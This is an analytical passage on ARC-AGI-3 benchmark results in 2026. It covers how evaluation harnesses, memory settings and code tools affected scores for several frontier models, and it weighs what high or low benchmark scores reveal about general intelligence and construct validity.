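The test conditions could also have caused some of the errors. OpenAI reports in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed confused largely because the testing software discarded its private reasoning after every action. A model that loses its reasoning between moves would have trouble sticking to a theory, which is the problem the analysts described in GPT-5.5. Opus's mistakes in ka59 are harder to explain this way, because it stuck to its theory for too long.

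## The ARC-AGI-3 scores: testing a model, or a model with its software

To play a game, a language model needs software, known as a **harness**, that shows it the screen, stores its notes and passes on its moves. Developers can make a harness do much more, such as let the model write and run its own programs. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the ARC Prize Foundation decided that official scores would use a plain harness, without tools or special features. It wanted to expose the models' weaknesses and make comparisons between companies fair.

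Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model treat each game as a programming problem and run Python code while it plays. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

Both sides of the later dispute could have cited this example. If the Duke harness happened to suit the first game, its engineers deserve some of the credit, just as Chollet credits the engineer when a program contains a ready-made solution. But Opus 4.6 evidently could win that game with the right software, which its official score of 0% did not show.

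### A player that forgets its own reasoning

Official scores stayed close to zero in the spring of 2026 and then rose quickly. In July, Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, compared with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month.

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol had done so badly, because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame two features of the official harness.

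The first is that Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. In cd82, the game with the bucket of paint, a model that had worked out what the bucket was for would have had to write this down or work it out again on the next move.

The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 screens reach that limit. By the third or fourth level, a player could easily have no record of the first, although later levels build on earlier ones.

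OpenAI tested Sol again with two settings from its own API, the interface through which developers' programs use its models. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

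OpenAI ran this test itself and didn't publish a separate score for each setting. But neither setting contains any information about the games. The obvious explanation for the higher score is that the settings let the model use what it had already learned, so the result is good evidence that the score from the official harness understated Sol's ability.

Sol's new score of 38.3% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares them. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, and Opus 5's comes from the harder semi-private ones, where Sol scored 7.8%. If the two settings had raised that score in the same proportion as on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5.

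OpenAI also used the published records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. The average on five of the easier public games must have been below 67%, which makes that estimate believable and Alberto's claim that people "reliably score >90%" very unlikely. By OpenAI's estimate, Sol with its memory intact was fairly close to the average tester on the public games, whereas the official harness had made it look far weaker.

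### Which software Chollet would allow

Chollet largely accepted the objection. In his reply, which The Decoder quotes, he allowed general-purpose API settings if a company offers them to all its users and didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out any harness made specially to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that companies would then be using different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

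This gives up part of the original idea of fairness. Identical software puts every model in the same position only if the models can use it equally well. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. People also disputed whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

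Chollet's proposed rule fits his definition of intelligence well. An empty memory adds nothing to the player's priors, because it contains no part of the solution before a game starts. A tool that divides the screen into objects adds to those priors, because it does some of the player's work in every game that has objects.

Other software is harder to classify. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists outside developers' results on the public games, includes a harness called Retrodict. It records every screen and doesn't let the model make further moves based on a theory until the theory correctly reproduces everything recorded so far. Checking theories this way is ordinary scientific method and isn't specific to any game. But Claude Opus 4.7 needed this check in ka59, where it kept clicking because of a false theory about teleporting. With Retrodict, a programmer has decided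 in advance that the model will check its theories.

A company could also train a model to keep records and test its theories without being prompted. The official rules would allow this, and the same habits would then count as the model's own. What counts as "the model" therefore depends partly on whether developers train an ability into it or supply that ability through separate software.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

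When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for it on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's own company offers for long conversations, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the results, with costs to the nearest hundred dollars:

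| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

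The foundation now reports both kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. But the scores that spread most widely after the launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this compares Astra on the Provider Adapter with Sol on the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

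Astra wrote precise notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced. In another game, it recorded a plan as a sequence of changes to the lengths of two mechanisms. Even with these notes, its best Standard score was 37 points below its best score with the Provider Adapter.

The bottom row of the table suggests that OpenAI's explanation for Sol doesn't fully account for Astra's scores. At the setting "none", Astra should have little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must come from how the harness handles the screens, the moves and the model's visible replies.

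Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, where it can keep its thoughts as notes, while a model that reasons privately loses whatever it doesn't copy into that reply. The foundation doesn't explain the difference, and chance may also have contributed.

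More reasoning mostly made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and the developer pays for each move. The Provider Adapter, the better harness, also saved money. In the 167 cases that both harnesses solved across the public and semi-private games, where a case is one game at one level of reasoning effort, it used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast.

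Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". TNW quotes them on OpenAI's launch figures, several of which changed after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. Choosing the best run makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, but much more with the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

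### Fewer actions than people

The foundation had expected that an AI system might learn to finish the games but would need many more actions than a person to find out how they worked. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The foundation still thinks that brute-force programs waste moves. But it now thinks that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, and tend to make little progress before that. This fits the games described earlier, in which Opus 4.7 won a first level and then made no progress on the second.

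The Provider Adapter is the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing models with people. The human testers who set the baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move and leaves it only short notes. A person with the same handicap would surely have played worse, and nobody would conclude that this person couldn't learn a game.

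Even with the Provider Adapter, people and models don't play under equal conditions. Testers earned a bonus for each game they finished within a session, so they had a reason to save time but no similar reason to save moves. Pressing a button to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. OpenAI reports that models don't know how they will be scored either, but a model can think between moves for as long as its developers will pay for. Some of Astra's advantage in moves may therefore come from having more time to think.

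The run that scored 99.9% cost an average of about $342 per game across 55 games, roughly 27 times what the foundation paid a tester per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation suggests that a tester's pay is the wrong comparison because most of it buys the person's time. It estimates that electricity equivalent to the energy a brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game. But that comparison is also uneven, because the price of using Astra covers more than electricity.

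The human baseline is also a median, so beating it only means playing more efficiently than a typical successful player. The best human players may have done as well as Astra, but the foundation hasn't published a comparison with them.

### Opus 5 and the claim of 99.95%

Before Astra appeared, other developers had already reported nearly perfect scores with a model that officially had 30.16%. Strands Agents makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the team describes a harness that let Claude Opus 5 complete every level. Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026) listed the result on 28 August. The harness works in a loop:

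1. It writes the current screen to a file as text and adds it to a log of the whole game.
2. Opus 5 searches the log, writes and runs scripts to test its ideas, and changes its strategy if the results contradict them.
3. The model writes a list of actions to another file.
4. The harness carries out the actions, records what happened, including any mistakes, and starts again.

Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for 25 games. The public set also has 25 games, so the jump "from 30% to 99.95%" almost certainly compares a score on the hidden games with a score on the easier public ones. Sol's two official scores, 7.8% and 13.3%, show that the choice of games alone can make a considerable difference. That choice can't explain a rise of 70 points by itself, but it means the whole rise shouldn't be attributed to the harness.

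Public games also let developers replay the same levels while they improve their software. Strands Agents presents its harness as the one developers use in everyday products. Its tools for searching files and running code are general, but the published code also has parts written for this benchmark, including an instruction that shows the model how to format its moves. The harness builds on PRO-LONG, another harness, whose makers had helped the foundation look for weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3. Under the rule Chollet proposed, the Strands harness would probably not qualify for an official score.

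Several outside developers had reached similar scores on the public games in July. On the community leaderboard, a harness called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400, Retrodict scored 99.9% for $654, and Tycho scored 100.0% for $2,986. These runs cost far less than the official Astra runs, although the public set has fewer than half as many games. By August, a score of 99.95% on the public set was therefore no longer unusual, though it was good evidence that Opus 5 could learn these games with code tools.

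Strands Agents contrasts its toolkit with the "custom harness" it thinks Astra needed, but the Strands harness seems to be the more customized of the two. It gives the model a log, a place to run code and a loop designed around planning moves, while the Provider Adapter keeps a conversation going with features OpenAI offers to every developer.

### Hidden games and small open models

The offline competition better tests whether such tools help on games that developers haven't seen. Entrants may write their own harnesses, but their programs must play a hidden set of games. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June 2026, to The Duck, a system by the research group Tufa Labs. The Duck used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a harness similar to the one from Duke. The model could view the screen as an image or text, zoom in on parts of it, and run Python code between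 moves.

Tufa Labs also tried giving the model handmade tools, but it did worse with them than when it could improvise. The third-placed team built a framework that could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. The team also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to its competition score, which is another reason to be careful with figures like 99.95%.

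According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the full competition in December with 72.56%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that 4,923 teams took part, with the Fields Model Initiative second, 1.40 points behind, and a team from NVIDIA another 11.86 points lower. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. If the winning entry still worked like The Duck, its score shows that letting a model write code helps on unfamiliar games, and not only on the public ones that teams could prepare for.

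Astra's results in PRO-LONG don't show how the model compares with people, because the human testers had no code tools. In tu93, a maze with guards, the foundation saw Astra first write a program to find its way through. Astra added a second program when it met the rules for combat and a third when it met moving patrols, and it used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. A person with a computer and some programming skill might also have beaten the human baseline. The foundation therefore treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

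Astra deserves some credit for writing the programs itself. A player given only a place to run code still has to discover that the game is a maze, whereas a harness that includes a maze solver supplies part of the answer.

### The scores reported in December

The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. The table combines the scores that Faisal reports for the three newest models with the earlier official scores:

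| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Faisal doesn't say which set of games the December scores come from, though the foundation normally tests commercial models on the semi-private set. He calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100%. He must mean in official tests, since Tycho had already reached 100% on the public games.

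The test has become saturated with the Provider Adapter, where Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are 2.5 points apart, compared with 20.5 points on the Standard harness. The wider gap might make the Standard scores more useful to a buyer ranking models, but they partly measure how well a model copes when it loses its reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, perhaps because it learns games better, takes better notes or happens to suit the harness. Testing Fable with its own company's memory features would help distinguish between these explanations.

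TNW argues instead that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This would be a strong objection to a harness like the one from Strands Agents, but it is weaker against the Provider Adapter because, as TNW notes, any developer can use the same features. People who use ChatGPT or Codex already get a model that keeps its reasoning and summarises long conversations, and hardly anyone uses one that discards its reasoning after every step.

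### Whether keeping good notes is part of the test

The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The harness supplies all the information a game requires, and the player only has to decide what to write down. A good argument for testing this is that any long project eventually produces more material than a model can keep in context, and a system that can't tell which facts it will need later will fail at such projects however well it reasons.

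But this is different from the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, which are exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. The foundation also defines general intelligence relative to people, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The human testers never had to play from notes alone, and nobody knows how well they would have done, so a model's failure under that rule can't show a gap between it and people.

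The Provider Adapter score is therefore better evidence of what the games were meant to test, which is whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person. By that measure, the games had stopped being hard for AI within six months of their release. It is less clear how much the harness contributed to the low scores at launch. The early models may have failed mainly because they couldn't work out the games, as Opus 4.6 did on the game where it scored 0% even with the Duke harness. But nobody has published official Provider Adapter scores for the models of March 2026, so it is unknown how much of the rise from under 1% to 99.9% came from better models and how much from better software.

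## What a high score says about wider capability

In March 2026, scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show that leading models were far from artificial general intelligence (AGI). When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, the ARC Prize Foundation called it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. Treating low and high scores differently can be reasonable, because failing a test and passing it can provide evidence of very different strength, and the two inferences depend on different conditions.

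### From failing easy tasks to lacking general intelligence

The argument from failure runs as follows:

1. Ordinary people can learn to do this task in a few minutes.
2. A system with general intelligence can learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently.
3. This system can't learn to do the task.
4. Therefore, this system doesn't have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is close to the foundation's definition of AGI, so most disputes are about the other two.

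The first premise is often false of individuals. The average tester failed about four in ten of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The argument works better if it compares success over many tasks and concludes that a system lacks general intelligence only if it does clearly worse than a typical person. The models of March 2026 did clearly worse on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which isn't clearly below the average tester's score of about 60%.

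The third premise is that the format does not hinder the system. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once it could keep its reasoning between moves, so the official software could have held models back. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder concluded that the format was not the bottleneck, because Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one game with software from Duke University. That result shows only that the model could read one game through different software.

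Even a sound argument of this kind shows only that a system isn't fully general, which leaves open how much it can do. Alberto contrasted Sol's low game score with the fact that models of its generation could already refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### From passing them to having it

The argument from success looks similar:

1. People do this task by using a general ability to learn.
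2. This system does the task.
3. Therefore, this system has a general ability to learn.

A high score doesn't prove that a system has wider capability, because the system may have done the tasks some other way. It would prove this only if the tasks couldn't be done without that capability. Most of ARC-AGI-1 can be done without it, since Cognizant's small network solves most of the tasks and can only colour in grids.

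A weaker premise may still be true: a system without a general ability to learn would be unlikely to pass. How unlikely depends on its preparation. Suppose that a system with general intelligence passes a certain test 95% of the time. A narrow system passes 5% of the time if it has never seen anything like the test, and 60% of the time after training on thousands of imitations. These numbers are invented, but they show how preparation affects the two inferences differently:

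| Narrow system's preparation | How much likelier a general system is to pass | How much likelier a narrow system is to fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95/5 = 19 times | 95/5 = 19 times |
| Thousands of imitations | 95/60 = 1.6 times | 40/5 = 8 times |

A pass and a failure are equally informative when a system has not been prepared for the benchmark. After preparation, a pass is very weak evidence of wider capability, but a failure is still fairly good evidence of a lack of it. The foundation can therefore consistently treat a low score as a sign that something is missing and a high score as inconclusive.

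The idea of preventing developers from preparing for a test is older than ARC. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, the psychologist Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts. Ilić and Gignac describe the harder version of his challenge in their 2024 study of language models. In that version, developers couldn't supply data or algorithms after learning what the tests contained.

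Even a system that passes without preparation has shown only that it can learn tasks like those in the test. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that ARC-AGI-1 measures learning within a narrow domain and therefore doesn't measure AGI. The foundation says something similar about ARC-AGI-3, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Yet ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". These statements are compatible, since a benchmark can measure progress towards general intelligence without being able to show that a system has reached it. But the claim that ARC-AGI measures progress requires evidence that scores rise with general ability outside the test.

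### When nobody can find a task that people can do and AI can't

Kamradt and Chollet share a second definition of AGI that doesn't depend on any one test. Kamradt told Scientific American that AGI will have arrived once nobody can find problems that "humans can do and AI cannot".

This definition doesn't require a theory of intelligence, only people who keep looking for tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. It is also hard to game, because even a developer who trains a model for every existing benchmark can't train it for one that nobody has invented yet. ARC Prize objects to the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It argues that developers can make a system skilled at known jobs with enough training data, so the system might still fail at a job they hadn't anticipated.

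Failing to find a gap between a model and people doesn't show that none exists. Suppose that designers pick 100 kinds of task at random, and a model matches people on all of them. It could still fail at about 3% of all kinds of task, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. In practice, designers try whatever they can think of rather than picking at random, so the result depends on their ingenuity, and they may look for the next gap among tasks similar to those in their last test.

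The search also covers only some of what people can learn. Kamradt's own examples of human learning include speaking English, driving a car and riding a bike. The foundation's tests are grids and games that fit on a screen, take minutes and have results that a computer can check. They can't show whether a machine could learn to ride a bike, or pick up a trade over several months by working beside someone who knows it.

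The phrase "humans can do" is also ambiguous. A machine with the abilities of one typical ARC-AGI-2 tester would fail many puzzles that someone else could solve. Taken literally, the definition sets a standard that no single person meets. Replacing "humans" with "most people" would fix this, but the designers would then have to drop many of their current puzzles and games.

The definition may also be too strict in another way, because a machine that matched people at everything except one peculiar kind of picture puzzle would not count as AGI. People can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, yet we still consider them generally intelligent. A test made up only of tasks that people do better than machines measures similarity to people as well as generality.

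### Choosing tasks because today's models fail them

If designers keep only tasks that people find easy and current models fail, those models will score zero, however capable they are. Later models will then seem to improve quickly, even if they are no more capable.

Suppose designers write 1,000 tasks, 400 hard and 600 easier. Model A solves 10% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easier ones, and chance determines which ones it solves within each group. It solves 520 in total, 40 hard and 480 easier. The designers drop the tasks A solved and publish the other 480, of which 360 are hard and 120 easier. They then test two new models. Model B is as good as A, solving the same share of each original group, but it solves different tasks. Model C is better, solving 30% of hard tasks and 90% of easier ones.

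| Model | All 1,000 tasks | The 480 published tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 0% |
| B, as good as A | 52% | 27.5% |
| C, better than A | 66% | 45% |

B solves 36 hard tasks and 96 easier ones from the published set, or 132 out of 480. Someone who saw only the published scores would think B was a breakthrough. C's real improvement of 14 points looks like 45, and more than half of that apparent improvement comes from the selection. The effect would be smaller if A and B tended to fail the same tasks, and would vanish if they failed exactly the same ones.

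The designers of Humanity's Last Exam threw out every question that the leading models answered correctly. The ARC benchmarks used this kind of filtering to a lesser extent. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed puzzles that programs from 2020 had solved, which had little direct effect on the language models of 2025. For ARC-AGI-3, they filtered the games using random play. The selection of individual tasks therefore can't explain much of the rise in scores on either ARC benchmark, and it could never take a model from near zero to 99.9%.

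Choosing a format because models fail at it has a similar effect. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Kamradt said that no AI system had beaten even one level in the foundation's internal tests. Every current model may fail at a format because it requires an ability they all lack, or because of a superficial problem that developers can fix, such as software that deletes the model's reasoning. Designers who choose the format with the lowest scores are likely to get some of both, and developers will quickly fix the superficial problems.

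Publicity also affects which benchmarks become well known. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get attention when the best models do badly on them. A new test of easy tasks that models already pass will interest hardly anyone, so the famous tests make models seem to fail at more than they do.

Because of these effects, a jump in the score doesn't necessarily mean an equal jump in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. On ARC-AGI-3, a model scores almost nothing in a game until it understands the rules, and then it usually plays efficiently. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore raise the score a great deal.

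### Whether ARC-AGI-1 gave early warning of reasoning models

One way to defend a benchmark is to show that it revealed something important before other tests did. ARC Prize (2025) claims that ARC-AGI "pinpointed" the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024. Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score stayed at around 34%. o3 then scored 75.7% at its lower-compute setting.

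ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while many other benchmarks were becoming saturated. This long plateau is good evidence that the puzzles required something that models did not gain from greater size or more training text. A critic who relied on ARC-AGI-1 would have been right that scaling alone left something out.

The claim of early detection is weaker. OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on SimpleBench in October 2024, two months before the o3 announcement. Ryan Greenblatt's program sampling and the competition's test-time training also both passed 40% on ARC that year without a reasoning model, so a rising score didn't by itself indicate that a new kind of model had arrived. The claim also rests on one success, which the foundation pointed out after the event.

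When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months, and the foundation, to its credit, kept to this interpretation. But Chollet did not predict what else the improved models would be able to do, so his prediction can't confirm that the score measures any wider capability.

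### Whether all benchmarks measure the same ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single number per person that accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. If language models have a similar factor, and scores on a puzzle benchmark correlate strongly with it, a high score would be a sign of wider ability.

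Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such a factor in 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

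They then calculated how strongly each test correlated with the general factor. The correlation was 0.96 for a set of mathematics questions, so the factor accounted for 92% (0.96²) of the differences between models on that set. It accounted for an average of 65.6% across all 12 tests, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Part of this gap may be due to the tests, which were less varied than a good human test battery and included nothing spatial.

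WinoGrande, a test made up of easy pronoun questions, was one of the 12. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with scores on a set of questions about law, business ethics and philosophy, but only 0.56 with scores on a set about elementary quantitative reasoning. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed WinoGrande to test common sense, yet it ranked these models in almost the same way as questions that require specialist knowledge.

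High correlations aren't enough to show what a test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (**convergent validity**), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (**discriminant validity**). In this sample, WinoGrande scores correlated highly with scores on other tests, but there was little evidence that WinoGrande measures anything distinct.

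More recent data show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

Epoch AI warns that release dates inflate these figures. Suppose two companies each release a model in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and every model beats all those from earlier years on both of two tests. Within each year, the first test ranks company X's model higher and the second ranks company Y's higher. The rank correlation between the tests is still 0.83, even though a buyer choosing between the two new models in any year would get opposite answers from them. A general factor can therefore partly reflect newer models being better at nearly everything.

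Epoch AI also looked for the fewest dimensions that would describe benchmark scores. The first dimension accounted for about half of the variation. SimpleBench had a weight of 0.27 in it, compared with 0.30 for the science exam GPQA Diamond, the highest of any benchmark, and 0.25 for the easier FrontierMath problems. So models that do well on SimpleBench's trick questions also tend to do well on expert exams.

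It is much less clear where the grid puzzles would fall. Ilić and Gignac didn't include any, and they call their tests of fluid reasoning "at best, acceptable". Epoch AI left out benchmarks created before 2023, including ARC-AGI-1, and no version of ARC-AGI is among the benchmarks that make up 80% of the weight in its first dimension. The plateau before 2024 suggests that ARC-AGI-1 was once fairly independent of other tests. By 2026 the leading models scored high on both ARC-AGI-1 and other tests, so it may no longer be as independent.

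A correlation between scores and wider capability would also hold only for systems built in a similar way. Knowing many rare words is a sign of wide reading in most people, but not in a Scrabble player who memorised the dictionary. Similarly, a high score is not a sign of wider capability in a network trained only on grids, and it may be a weaker sign in a large model trained heavily on them.

### Comparing people and models on one scale

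*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's combined index, gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two numbers. This works well for comparing models with each other, but not with people.

GPT-4 did much better than people without specialist knowledge on MMLU, the academic exam. If capability is a single number, GPT-4's must be higher than theirs. But people did far better than GPT-4 on GAIA's errands, even when it had plugins, so its number must be lower. No choice of difficulties for the two tests can remove the contradiction. (GAIA's human testers were mostly graduates, but it is hard to believe that this explains a gap of 77 points.)

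*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reaches the same conclusion about tasks that are trivial for people and hard for AI, and tries four dimensions instead of one. Benchmarks like GAIA and ARC can therefore reveal a weakness that all current models share. Correlations between models would miss it, because a shared weakness can't affect how the models rank against one another.

### Puzzle scores and useful work

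Buyers and policymakers mostly want to know what work a model can do. METR, a research organisation, measures this by task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. According to a reader's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a single benchmark typically accounted for 62% of the variation in task length between models, less than Epoch AI's combined index did. Some benchmarks did better, but none shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so the differences between them were probably noise.

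Task length and benchmark scores have both risen steadily over time, so almost any benchmark would predict task length to some extent. This makes the 62% less impressive than it sounds. A more useful study would need many more than 13 models, all released within a few months of each other, to test whether those with higher puzzle scores also do better at long tasks.

According to Faisal, the foundation said in its December 2026 announcement that two claimed mathematical results drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration. The results were OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Faisal doesn't say whether mathematicians have checked the proofs. Even if they are correct, the overlap is weak evidence that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict success in mathematical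 research, because almost any long project requires those four abilities. The Erdős result also came when official ARC-AGI-3 scores were still low, which suggests that the games weren't an early indicator of this kind of success.

### How often benchmark designers check what they measure

Missing evidence of this kind is common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each:

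| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compare it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions that papers did provide were contested. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also leaves out benchmarks that developers released without peer review, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out too late to be in it.

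The ARC benchmarks do better than most on the same list. Chollet's definition of intelligence is unusually precise, and the ARC Prize Foundation has tested hundreds of people. They are weakest on comparison with other tests, which Chollet called for in 2019.

Bean and colleagues also recommend testing secondary skills separately. Before asking a model to transform a grid, for instance, a tester could ask it to copy one. If it can't, its failure on the puzzle is weak evidence that it missed the rule. They also advise designers to study the errors. If models fail because they lack the target ability, the benchmark is probably measuring that ability, but if they fail for another reason, the benchmark may need changing. In the ConceptARC experiments with images, for example, models gave the right rule with many of their wrong grids.

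Some researchers warn that a popular benchmark can become less valid even if nobody trains on it. The field keeps the methods that raise scores on the benchmark and abandons the others, so it gradually adapts to the test. Test-time training on rotated and recoloured grids may be an example.

They consider the GSM8K problem set generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning. It seems sensible to treat the ARC series the same way. A high ARC-AGI-2 score is good evidence that a model can infer new rules in coloured grids, but it is less clear that the score shows general intelligence.

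### What Chollet, Mitchell and the sceptics disagree about

Chollet thinks that rapid progress on his benchmarks is real progress towards AGI, though no single score proves that AGI has arrived. He reasons that useful skills don't show how a system would deal with something its developers hadn't foreseen, which a test of unfamiliar tasks addresses directly.

Melanie Mitchell agrees that learning new concepts from a few examples matters, but doubts that accuracy on the puzzles shows it, since models can produce correct grids using unintended rules. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets her demand for tests that vary the same concept, because later levels require the player to reuse what it learned earlier. However, Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that it would recognise the same concept in a different setting.

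A more practical view is that puzzle scores matter little either way. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all improve because developers pay to improve each one. If the contingent explanation is right, a model could become useful at most jobs without ever learning new things efficiently, and a high ARC score would mainly show that the model's developers had worked on ARC.

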